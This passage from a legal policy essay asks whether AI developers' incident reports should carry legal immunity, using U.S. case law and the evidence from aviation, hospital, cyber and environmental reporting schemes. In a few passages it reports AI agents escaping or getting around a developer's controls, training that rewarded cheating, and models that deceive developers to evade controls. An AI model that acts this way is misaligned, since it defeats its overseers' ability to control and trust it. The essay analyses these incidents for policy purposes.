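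The material-falsity rule makes a knowledge exception safer for reporters, because a plaintiff cannot defeat the immunity by finding a wrong date or a clumsy phrase. A judge can also apply the rule before trial by assuming that the plaintiff's account of the conversation is correct and asking whether the errors mattered. But the Supreme Court ruled more than nine years after Doyle's call, and by then the airline had lost before a jury and on appeal. A company that knows about this case might doubt that the exception would affect only reporters who lied.

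The rule would be harder to apply to an AI incident report with several kinds of reader. Suppose a developer correctly describes the flaw that let its agents escape, but wrongly claims that it received its first alert on July 5 rather than June 27. The wrong date wouldn't affect what a competitor did if it only wanted to patch the same flaw, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether the developer responded too slowly. A statute would have to specify which reader to consider when applying the rule.

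### Banks that report their customers

Federal law requires banks to report suspected crimes to the government and prohibits them from telling the customer. Under the U.S. Code, a bank is not liable to anyone for reporting a "possible violation" of the law to a government agency. The statute contains no explicit exception for lies, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether it contains an implied one.

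Let W. Lee was a managing director at Bankers Trust in New Jersey. In 1995, he asked two employees to find out whether the bank could keep unclaimed money in old accounts instead of handing it to the state. The bank later suspected that the employees had moved money it was not entitled to keep, and one of them blamed Lee. Lee resigned in June 1996. He claimed that the bank had then sent prosecutors a defamatory report about him, and he sued.

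In *Lee v. Bankers Trust Company* (McLaughlin, 1999), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that the statute gave banks an "unqualified privilege". Lee would therefore have lost even if the bank had acted in bad faith. The court also noted that Congress had removed a good-faith requirement from an earlier draft of the law.

The court also made a practical argument. A bank is not allowed to reveal what it reported, or even whether it reported anything. If a plaintiff could sue by alleging a dishonest report, the bank would have to prove its honesty without showing the report to anyone. The Southern District of Indiana added in *Gregory v. Bank One, Corp. Inc* (2002) that a bank cannot solve this problem by waiving confidentiality. An AI law that combined a strict reporting privilege with a knowing-falsehood exception would put developers in the same position,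 unless it let a judge read the report in private.

The First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and most of New England, agreed with the Second in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular de Puerto Rico* (2003). In 1995, Palmer Stoutt deposited a $300,000 cheque at Banco Popular. The cheque was drawn on his account at another bank, and the account did not have the money. He expected to cover it with profits from an investment, but the investment was a scam and he lost everything. Banco Popular reported him to the FBI for suspected cheque fraud. Federal agents arrested him and a grand jury indicted him, but prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. Stoutt claimed a bank manager had known about the arrangement and encouraged it.

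The First Circuit found the policy arguments evenly balanced. It accepted that requiring good faith might not discourage many reports, and that without the requirement some people would have no remedy against malicious accusations. Against the requirement, a dispute about what a banker honestly believed is hard to resolve without a trial, and the authorities already screen reports before acting on them and can prosecute reporters who lie. The court ruled for the bank because of the statute's wording and history. It saw little sign of bad faith in any case, since Stoutt had admitted writing a cheque that he knew his account could not cover.

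The Eleventh Circuit had taken a different view in 1997. First Union had let federal agents see records of two electronic transfers to Patricia Lopez solely because they asked. The government later seized about $271,000 from her account and returned about $163,000. Lopez sued the bank for violating her privacy. Carnes (1997) wrote in *Lopez v. First Union National Bank of Florida* that a bank disclosing a possible crime needs a "good faith suspicion" that somebody may have broken the law. The facts Lopez alleged did not show that First Union had suspected anything, so the court let her case continue.

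The courts disagree less about knowingly false reports than this suggests. Nobody alleged that First Union had said anything false about Lopez. The Eleventh Circuit could have ruled for her without requiring good faith, because handing over records on request does not disclose a possible crime. *Lee* criticised that court for never explaining where the good-faith requirement came from. But under the Eleventh Circuit's wording, a bank would lose protection if it accused a customer it knew to be innocent. The Louisiana Second Circuit Court of Appeal (2022) still recognised a split between the federal courts on good faith.

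Congress narrowed the bank provision in 2001. A voluntary report must now go to a government agency, and the immunity does not affect civil or criminal cases brought by governments. These limits make it easier to defend a rule with no exception for knowingly false reports. An investigator can check an accusation before it does much damage, and a prosecutor can charge the person who invented it. A false report sent to a dozen competitors or published online would not go through that check.

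### What an exception would gain and cost

People harmed by a false report have the strongest argument for an exception. Suppose a developer privately tells five others that a supplier's software let the developer's agents escape, though it knows from its own logs that an employee had switched off a safeguard. The supplier could lose most of its customers. It could sue over a deliberate lie under ordinary defamation law, but immunity without an exception would take that claim away, and the public would gain nothing from the lie.

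An exception for knowingly false reports also makes other reports more useful. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, so some readers will suspect a report that blames a rival. If readers know that liars can be sued, they have more reason to act on a warning without first checking it. In principle, the exception doesn't harm honest reporters, because nobody can prove they knew a report was false if they didn't.

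An honest reporter may have to spend a lot of money before a court agrees that it was honest. Under Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff alleging fraud must describe the false statement in detail but may allege knowledge "generally", as long as the allegation is plausible. Plausibility is often easy to establish after a complicated incident, because some engineer will have proposed a different explanation, and the plaintiff can claim that the company knew from this that its report was wrong. The case can then reach discovery, so even an unsuccessful claim about the shared report can produce evidence for a claim about the incident itself.

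When the reporter is a large company, it may also be unclear whose knowledge counts. One engineer may know that an alert arrived in June, while the person writing the report honestly believes that the first one came in July. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court looked at the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing the statement, and did not treat the newspaper as knowing everything in its files. A reporting statute should expressly adopt the same rule. Otherwise a company would have to question every employee before sending an urgent warning. But the rule also gives managers a reason not to ask, so it works best if the company must make reasonable enquiries before its final report.

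Recklessness is a particularly awkward standard for early reports. An engineer who sends a warning on the first day of an investigation will usually have serious doubts about the cause. If she states her best guess as a fact, a plaintiff can call it reckless. She can avoid most of this risk by writing that she suspects a cause but has not confirmed it. That wording is also more useful to the reader, but a nervous lawyer may prefer to delete the guess.

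A statute with an exception for reporters who were reckless about the truth would add little to the common-law privilege, which has the same limit. Its main benefits would be a single rule in every state and protection for reports sent to a wider audience. To give reporters substantially more protection, Congress would need to limit the exception to those who knew their reports were false.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that under complete immunity, developers send 1,000 reports a year, of which 990 are honest and 10 are lies. Each lie does $3 million of damage, and each honest report prevents $200,000 of damage on average. Defending an honest reporter in court costs $300,000. The table compares three exceptions, also using invented figures for how many lies each exception would deter and how many honest reporters plaintiffs would sue under it.

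| Exception | Damage avoided | Cost of defending honest reporters | Honest reports that could vanish before the losses exceed the gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6 lies deterred: $18 million | 20 lawsuits: $6 million | 60 |
| Knowledge or recklessness | 7 lies deterred: $21 million | 60 lawsuits: $18 million | 15 |
| Knowledge, proved by clear and convincing evidence | 5 lies deterred: $15 million | 5 lawsuits: $1.5 million | 67 |

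In the first row, the exception saves $12 million after legal costs, which equals the value of 60 honest reports. It would still be worthwhile if it scared off 30 honest reports, but not if it scared off 100. The recklessness standard does badly because I assumed, for this example, that it triples the number of lawsuits and deters only one more lie.

The calculation leaves out compensation because a payment from a liar to a victim only transfers money. Someone who values compensation for its own sake would accept losing more honest reports to secure it. The calculation also treats all honest reports as equally valuable, but an early warning about a serious flaw may be worth far more than the average report, and lawyers are most likely to delay early warnings.

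### Other ways to deter lies

Congress could give reporters complete immunity from private lawsuits and rely on prosecutors to punish those who lie. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1001, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction is a crime, punishable in most cases by up to five years in prison. The statement does not have to be under oath, and the law covers voluntary reports as well as required ones. Private parties cannot sue under the statute, so an honest reporter would not have to fear a lawsuit from a competitor.

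The same features limit how much criminal liability deters false reports. Prosecutors must prove the lie beyond reasonable doubt, and they have many other cases to pursue. A supplier that loses its customers over a false report usually gets no compensation from a prosecution. The statute may also not apply if a developer lies only to its competitors or to a private reporting body, because the federal government may have no role. Criminal liability is therefore a better substitute for private lawsuits when the report goes to a federal agency.

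An agency could also fine reporters who lie. It would not need to meet the criminal standard of proof, and it could compare a report with the company's logs. But Congress would have to authorize the fines, and a neutral body that promises never to punish anyone could not impose them without losing reporters' trust.

The *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986* suggests a compromise. If a hospital substantially fails to report disciplinary action against doctors, the Department of Health and Human Services can investigate, offer a hearing and publish the hospital's name. The hospital then loses one of its immunities for three years. Congress could similarly let an agency decide whether a developer knew its report was false, and allow private lawsuits only if the agency finds that it did. That would stop plaintiffs from starting a case with only an accusation, though victims would depend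 on an agency that might be slow or reluctant to act.

Raising the burden of proof, as the Year 2000 act does, keeps the victim's claim but makes it harder to win. A judge can consider the higher burden when deciding whether the case should go to trial, but it does little to stop a lawsuit at the start. To stop securities fraud suits earlier, Congress requires plaintiffs to allege facts that strongly suggest the defendant's state of mind, and usually allows no discovery until the judge has ruled on whether the complaint is adequate. The same two rules would address the main objection to a knowledge exception.

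Congress can also make unsuccessful plaintiffs pay the defendant's legal costs. Under the U.S. Code's *Immunity for reports of suspected terrorist activity or suspicious behavior and response*, a person whom a court finds immune recovers all reasonable legal costs from the plaintiff. This discourages speculative lawsuits, but it also threatens people who have honest claims they cannot prove. Under the health care statute, defendants recover costs only if the lawsuit was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

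### Can a state court decide that a federal agency was deceived?

If a developer lies to a federal agency, a state court may have to decide what the agency was told and whether the lie mattered. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court restricted one kind of lawsuit that raises these questions.

The case concerned bone screws that surgeons had implanted in patients' spines. The manufacturer had twice failed to get FDA clearance for that use. With help from a consultant, the Buckman Company, it then obtained clearance for use in arm and leg bones. Patients who said the screws had injured them sued Buckman, alleging that it had deceived the FDA about the intended use and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market.

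The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the patients. It reasoned that the FDA can investigate and punish fraud itself and must balance punishment against its other aims. If state juries could also punish companies for deceiving the agency, companies might send it masses of unnecessary documents to protect themselves. Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result but noted that the case would have been different if the FDA itself had found fraud.

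Appeals courts then disagreed about a Michigan law that protected drug makers from injury claims if the FDA had approved the drug. A company lost this protection if it had withheld or misrepresented information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004), the plaintiff sued over liver failure suffered after taking the painkiller Duract. The Sixth Circuit held that *Buckman* prevented a court from applying the exception unless the federal government itself had found fraud. It left the rest of the Michigan law in force, so the company kept its immunity.

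The Second Circuit reached the opposite result in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), in which Michigan patients blamed the diabetes drug Rezulin for injuring their livers. The court reasoned that these patients were bringing ordinary injury claims and that evidence of fraud on the FDA mattered only for defeating the company's defence, whereas in *Buckman* the fraud had been the whole claim. The Supreme Court reviewed the decision in 2008 but divided 4–4, which left it in place without settling the question for other courts.

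*Desiano* better describes what the patients were suing over, but *Garcia* gives more weight to what the jury would have to do. Either way, the jury must work out how a federal agency would have reacted to the truth. If a state's reporting law offers immunity with an exception for lies, a court might strike out the exception and keep the immunity, as happened in *Garcia*.

A federal statute can avoid this problem. *Buckman* depended on an implied conflict with federal law, and no such conflict exists if Congress makes immunity depend on whether the reporter lied. In *Hoeper*, a Colorado jury considered whether an airline had misled the TSA, and the Supreme Court did not suggest that a state jury was barred from doing so. Congress should therefore write any exception for AI incident reports into the federal statute and specify that state courts may apply it.

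### Misleading omissions

A report can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a developer writes that it received an alert on July 5 and repaired the affected server the same day, but leaves out an alert from June 27. Readers will assume that the problem began in July. If the developer knows they will, it would probably lose protection under the airline statute, which has an exception for reports that the reporter knows to be misleading. The medical-device statute refers only to "falsity", so a hospital that did the same would have a better argument for keeping its protection.

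If the developer had written nothing about alerts, it would have omitted the information without creating a false impression of when the problem started. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that investors can sue over half-truths, but not over pure silence, under one of the main rules against securities fraud. Section 1001 also covers concealing important facts, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose them, which a voluntary reporting scheme does not create.

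A reporting statute should treat silence more leniently than half-truths. Developers have good reasons to leave out some details, such as instructions that would help another attacker or the name of an affected customer. If developers could lose their immunity over any omission, plaintiffs would challenge each redaction. A developer can make an omission much less misleading by saying that it left something out, and a statute could expressly protect reports that do so. If the government needs particular facts, such as the date of the first alert, it can require them on a form and fine companies that leave them blank.

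### Early reports that turn out to be wrong

A developer that honestly reports the wrong cause on Monday and learns the right one on Friday has not lied. The statute on threats to passenger transport makes this explicit, because its test is what the person knew "at the time that person made that report". Without such wording, a plaintiff may treat a later correction as proof that the first version was dishonest. Readers may also treat it as evidence of an attempt to play down the incident, as the members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI did.

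Most of these statutes do not specify what happens if a reporter discovers a mistake and does not correct it. This matters more for a shared warning than for a phone call about a passenger, because other companies may rely on the warning for months. CIRCIA will require companies to update their reports promptly when they obtain substantially new or different information. A voluntary scheme could protect the original report permanently but exclude harm that occurs after the developer knew of a serious error and had a reasonable time to correct it. That would give developers a reason to correct their reports without punishing them for reporting quickly.

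A correction should also not be treated as an admission. Under the U.S. Code's *Safety report disclaimers*, a company's report to the FDA about a food, drug or medical device is not necessarily an admission that the product caused harm, and the company may later deny that it did. A similar rule would let an AI developer name its own model as a possible cause on the first day, before it had finished checking the logs.

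## Do legal protections lead to more reporting?

Congress has usually assumed that legal protections lead to more reporting, and in *Guillen* the Supreme Court did not require proof. The evidence is patchy, and it is stronger for some protections than for others. Regulators who promise leniency seem to receive more reports, but mainly about violations they had a good chance of discovering anyway. The evidence for reporting privileges and immunity for sharing comes largely from surveys and interviews in which organisations say legal protection is important. Most of these protections also came with something else that encourages reporting, such as a trusted recipient, so it is hard to tell what effect the law itself had.

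### Fifty years of reports to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

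The FAA began collecting reports of such incidents in 1975, but soon asked NASA to take over. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its power to punish people "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA, which has no such power, opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in April 1976 with money from the FAA.

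Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and reports it to NASA. An analyst reads her report, may phone her for more detail, and then removes anything that could identify her. NASA stamps the date on the part of the form with her name and returns it to her. If the FAA learns of the violation from radar, it can still find that she broke the rules and put that on her record. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the stamped slip shows that she reported within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

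This waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct suggesting that the pilot is unqualified. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. A federal regulation prohibits the FAA from using any other report against the person who filed it.

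NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, though in February 2026 it received 8,846. More than half of that month's reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots, and only 260 came from mechanics.

These figures show that people will report many mistakes under the right conditions, but they do not show how much the waiver contributes, because NASA's independence, the removal of names and the waiver have all been part of the system since its early years. Report numbers also depend on how much people fly. General Aviation News (2023) reported that NASA expected over 100,000 reports that year, 52 percent more than in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic.

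Better evidence comes from the 1980s, when the FAA installed software that automatically recorded planes under air traffic control coming too close together. Pilots who strayed from their assigned altitude then had more reason to want the penalty waiver for reporting to NASA. Michal Tamuz found in *The Impact of Computer Surveillance on Air Safety Reporting* (1987) that reports to NASA increased afterwards. The waiver probably does motivate pilots, but on this evidence it works best for mistakes that the regulator is likely to notice, because pilots have less to gain from it when a mistake leaves no trace.

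The system also offers little protection from private lawsuits. A plaintiff can learn little from NASA's anonymised copy of a report, but no rule stops a court from asking the pilot for her own copy. The waiver does not cover accidents, which cause most lawsuits. The most successful voluntary reporting system in the United States therefore provides evidence for limiting enforcement against people who report and for having a neutral body receive the reports, but almost none on whether developers need immunity from negligence or defamation claims.

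### Reports that go to the airline

NASA's analysts remove names from the reports they receive, so they cannot retrain a crew that reports a mistake. Many airlines therefore run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to the airline itself. A committee with one member each from the airline, the employees' union and the FAA reviews the reports and usually has to agree on what to do. The FAA promises not to fine or suspend people whose reports the committee accepts. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs, intentional falsification or deliberate disregard for safety.

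Because the airline keeps these reports, plaintiffs can ask for them in discovery, and judges have disagreed about whether they are privileged. The first major ruling followed the crash of an American Airlines plane near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, which killed 159 people. In *In re Air Crash Near Cali* (1997), a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for the programme's reports because the judge thought disclosure would seriously discourage employees from filing them. Plaintiffs could still overcome the privilege by showing a strong enough need.

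In August 2006, a Comair plane took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. Comair asked for the same privilege, and a federal court in Kentucky refused in *In re Air Crash at Lexington* (2008). Congress had limited the FAA's power to release safety information that airlines submit voluntarily, but it had not barred plaintiffs from getting that information from the airlines, and the court was unwilling to add that protection itself.

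These programmes are still common after the Lexington ruling, which suggests that employees don't report mainly because they expect a privilege in civil cases. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists 292 participating members in the foundation's programme for smaller operators in the first half of 2025. Pilots may care more about their own jobs than about the airline's lawsuits. The pilots' programme at American Airlines lapsed in late 2008 because the airline and the union could not agree on how far to protect pilots from discipline. But an airline's lawyers decide whether it joins a programme, and they have more reason to worry about discovery.

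A legal protection may reassure a company without reassuring the engineer who saw the problem. If she expects a bad performance review for speaking up, immunity from defamation claims will not persuade her to report it.

### How many hospitals use the federal privilege

Hospitals have had a strong reporting privilege since the Patient Safety Act took effect, but only if they work with a patient safety organization, so participation gives some idea of how much they value the privilege. In 2018, federal inspectors surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, and 79 percent of those eligible replied. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found that 59 percent worked with a patient safety organization.

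Of the hospitals that had joined, 83 percent said the legal protections were a very important reason. More said the same about learning from the organization's analysis (87 percent) and improving safety (94 percent). Hospitals could rate several reasons as very important, so the survey does not show how many would have joined without the privilege.

The other 41 percent of hospitals had access to the same privilege but did not use it. Of these, 97 percent thought the programme duplicated other safety work, 87 percent mentioned the workload, and almost three-quarters were unsure how well the law would protect their data. One patient safety organization told the inspectors that some Florida hospitals were withholding reports because of this uncertainty. This is only one organization's account, but it is what one would expect after *Charles*.

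Some of the growth in participation may have come from an insurance rule rather than from legal protections. Since 2017, insurers selling plans on the Affordable Care Act exchanges have generally been allowed to contract with a hospital of more than 50 beds only if it works with a patient safety organization or has a comparable safety programme. More than two-thirds of the participating hospitals in the survey had joined within the previous five years, a period that includes when the rule took effect.

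A follow-up study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), gives no newer participation rate. It describes a programme that has helped individual hospitals but done much less to spread lessons nationally. Patient safety organizations can send anonymised data to a national database, but of the 44 that said they worked with hospitals, only three sent any in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organization said it collects 500,000 a year.

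Some hospitals feared that HHS would see their reports in the database and punish them, although a contractor removes identifying details before HHS receives anything. Clearer rules might ease that fear, but the hospitals also need to believe that officials will follow the rules. The organizations had other reasons to stay out. The database accepts only one standard format, which many of them do not use, and experts told the inspectors that its analyses were too general to be worth the effort. The inspectors interviewed only five organizations and four hospitals, so they could not say how common each reason was.

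### The cyber shield before and after it lapsed

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a different kind of test because its liability shield stayed the same for almost ten years while the amount of sharing changed greatly. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs a free system that automatically passes technical details of threats among companies and government agencies. The figures in the table come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). Non-federal participants are mostly companies but include state and foreign governments.

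| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Non-federal participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

According to The Record, the inspectors' 2024 report attributed the 93 percent fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022 mainly to one federal agency, which had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from a single cybersecurity company that joined in March and supplied more than 80 percent of the indicators. The shield cannot explain either change. It protects private companies, so it had no bearing on the agency's decision to stop sharing.

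The loss of participants is more informative. The number of non-federal members fell by 72 percent between 2020 and 2023, even though the liability shield still covered them. The inspectors criticised CISA for doing too little to recruit and keep members. They asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied, so the reasons for leaving remain unclear. At the least, the shield did not keep companies in a programme they no longer found worthwhile.

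Some of them may have continued to share elsewhere. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) lists many other channels, including emails, briefings and industry portals. The automated system's figures leave out most of these channels. The figures also count short technical entries, so a year with ten million indicators may contain fewer useful explanations of what went wrong than a year with one million.

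The shield's first lapse lasted six weeks and ended on November 12, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Two weeks into the lapse, Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025) reported, citing industry sources, that companies were sharing information with the government more slowly because they were consulting their lawyers more often. Losing the shield could plausibly have this effect, and delay is harmful because attackers change their methods quickly, but the article did not measure the slowdown.

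An opinion piece in CyberScoop claimed that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70 percent, citing "preliminary data" from groups it did not name. Even if the figure is right, the lapse may not explain the whole drop, because the government shutdown began the same day and sent many of CISA's staff home. The automated system's history also shows how much one participant can change the total.

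The lapse is therefore decent evidence that the shield speeds up some decisions to share. We can infer little from it about how much sharing the shield produces, because companies could reasonably hope that Congress would soon protect them again. A permanent repeal might have a larger effect.

### Environmental audits

Environmental law allows a comparison between states with and without legal protection. In 1993, Oregon passed a law to encourage companies to audit their own factories for violations, and about half the states later adopted similar laws. Some laws made the audit documents privileged, some waived penalties for violations that companies disclosed, and many did both.

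The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disliked many of these laws and introduced its own Audit Policy in 1995. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and normally fixes it within 60 can avoid the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. It must still pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and it offers no privilege for the audit report.

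In 1998, the National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial facilities in states with and without audit laws. It found that the laws had no measurable effect on how often facilities audited themselves or disclosed violations. Many companies already wanted to find problems before an inspector did, much as the Ninth Circuit had assumed in *Dowling*.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found a more favourable result. It examined the facilities that disclosed violations under the EPA's policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for those violations, and also if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them. The study is probably the best evidence that legal protection increases reporting, because it compares protected facilities with unprotected ones and uses actual disclosures,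 whereas the 1998 survey relied on what companies said.

The study has limits. States choose whether to pass these laws, and those that do may differ from other states in their industries or in how they treat business. The data also could not include violations that nobody discovered, so the study cannot show what share of all violations companies disclosed.

Both halves of the finding fit what Tamuz saw among pilots. Leniency appeals only to people who otherwise expect to be punished, so a regulator that promises it also needs to carry out inspections. Immunity from private lawsuits should work the same way to some extent, since a company gains most from it when it expects people to find out about the incident and sue.

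### What else makes people report

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in the incident reporting systems of nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems by features such as purpose, who reports to whom, whether reporting is mandatory, and who can learn the reporter's identity.

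Their clearest conclusion matches the Institute of Medicine's warning that one system rarely succeeds at both learning and accountability. If a regulator asks for voluntary reports and then fines the people who file them, people will stop reporting. They suggest AI may need separate systems for the two purposes, as aviation has. They also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people, because no single group sees every problem. The FAA, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

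The comparison is useful for designing a system, but it cannot isolate the effect of any one feature. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so their sample contains few failures. The features also tend to occur together, so nine industries are too few to separate their effects statistically.

One example suggests that people report readily when they have little to fear. A study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife estimated that 91 percent reached the FAA's databases. Pilots are unlikely to be blamed for hitting a goose, and the report takes little time. Reports of a pilot's own errors presumably need more protection, although no comparable figure exists for how many such errors go unreported.

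Useful feedback also matters. One patient safety organization told the HHS Office of Inspector General that its membership had quadrupled since it began holding "safe tables", private meetings where hospitals discuss their mistakes. Providers who hesitated to submit a written report would talk there. Both the written reports and the meetings could qualify for the privilege, so the privilege alone cannot explain why providers were more willing to talk. Meetings leave less on paper, but they also let hospitals learn from each other immediately.

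A mandate can replace some of these incentives, but a company still cannot report what it has not noticed. Under a mandate, legal protections are most likely to matter for the parts of a report that the law does not specify, such as an engineer's opinion of why a safeguard failed. None of these studies measured how frank reports were, so they cannot confirm this.

### More reports and fewer accidents

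The number of reports an organisation files depends on how many incidents happen, how many it notices and how many of those it decides to report. Legal protection directly affects only the decision to report. Hospitals also fail to notice many incidents. About a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2018, and the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals' own systems missed about half of the harmful events. Even if every hospital shared everything in those systems, the missed events would remain unreported.

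A falling number of reports can therefore be good or bad news. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation filed fewer reports in 2025, although the legal protections had not changed. They filed 210 in January and 146 in June, and the foundation suggested several explanations, including better weather, safer flying and less willingness to report. The *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports for the full year. The foundation treated the decline from the year before as an encouraging sign, but promised to check whether "Reporting Fatigue" was partly responsible.

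A rise in the number of reports can also be misleading. Patient advocates told the HHS Office of Inspector General that some hospitals may be reporting incidents to patient safety organizations only to hide them from patients' families. The inspectors did not verify this. If it happens, the privilege increases the number of protected reports without adding any information that hospitals would not have recorded anyway, and patients can find out less.

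Reports also do little good unless somebody studies them. NASA issued 36 safety alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month. An older InvestigateWest article found that staff fully processed only 20 percent of reports, and quoted the system's director saying its funding had been flat since 1997. In cybersecurity, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the automated system had gained participants in 2019 and 2020 but CISA had made limited progress improving the quality of the information.

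Some reports have led to safer practices. NASA's data contributed to a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical stages of a flight. But NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents its system has prevented.

National data show less benefit from hospitals' reports. Among hospitals that work with patient safety organizations, 80 percent told inspectors that their feedback had helped prevent further incidents. Yet the share of hospitalised Medicare patients who suffered harm was 27 percent in 2008, the year HHS issued the programme's rules, and 25 percent in 2018. These rates cover both participating and non-participating hospitals, and harm might have increased without the programme, but they do rule out a dramatic national improvement.

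Toffel and Short addressed the question more directly in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). They found that companies that disclosed violations to the EPA and committed to policing themselves went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators had also started to inspect these companies less, which may explain some of the apparent improvement in compliance but less easily explains the improvement in environmental performance. The companies had also chosen to come forward, and may already have decided to clean up before they did.

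## What protects frontier AI incident reports today?

As of early December 2026, an American frontier developer that files a required incident report can expect the state to withhold it from public records requests, but gets little other protection. California requires reports of the most serious incidents and New York will start doing so in January, but neither state keeps a report out of court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical warnings about cyber threats, but it does not cover several of the incidents developers disclosed this autumn. Federal officials have also published guidance and recommended leniency, but neither binds a court.

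### What California asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk.

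Under SB 53, an incident is critical if death or injury results from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or from the developer losing control of a model. An incident is also critical if a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

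Under this definition, California officials could plausibly decide that the Hugging Face break-in falls below the threshold. The break-in injured nobody, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. The category for deceptive models is harder to rule out. OpenAI's agents got around the company's controls, and the exclusion for tests may not apply because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. But an official could reasonably answer that exploiting a software flaw does not deceive the developer, or that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

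Even when a developer must report an incident, it does not have to explain much. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met these requirements in a page, without mentioning the June 27 alert or the training that rewarded cheating. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report, which encourages it to file a report but not to be candid in it.

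SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. The statute (text at CounselStack) also lets state officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies, so one that received a copy would have to rely on the exemptions in the federal Freedom of Information Act to withhold it.

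Large developers must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The bill, in the copy hosted by the law firm Sidley, provides a confidential channel for submitting these summaries, and the same public-records exemption covers them. The summaries could mention near misses that fall outside the definition of an incident, though the developer decides how much detail to include.

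SB 53 contains no reporting privilege, immunity for sharing or non-waiver clause. A plaintiff with an underlying claim can therefore ask the developer for its copy of the report. A developer that attached its lawyers' analysis would also risk waiving privilege.

General California law offers more protection against lawsuits over sharing a report. Section 47 of the state's Civil Code gives statements made in official proceedings absolute protection from defamation claims, and courts have applied it to many communications that ask an agency to act. A supplier blamed in a report to the Office of Emergency Services would probably struggle to sue over it, even if the developer had lied. But this protection would not cover a copy that the developer sent to competitors or posted on its website.

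SB 53 gives clearer protection to some employees. It bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities. This protection might matter more to an engineer than a bar on defamation suits, but it does not cover reports of near misses that involve neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach of the law.

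### New York's shorter deadline

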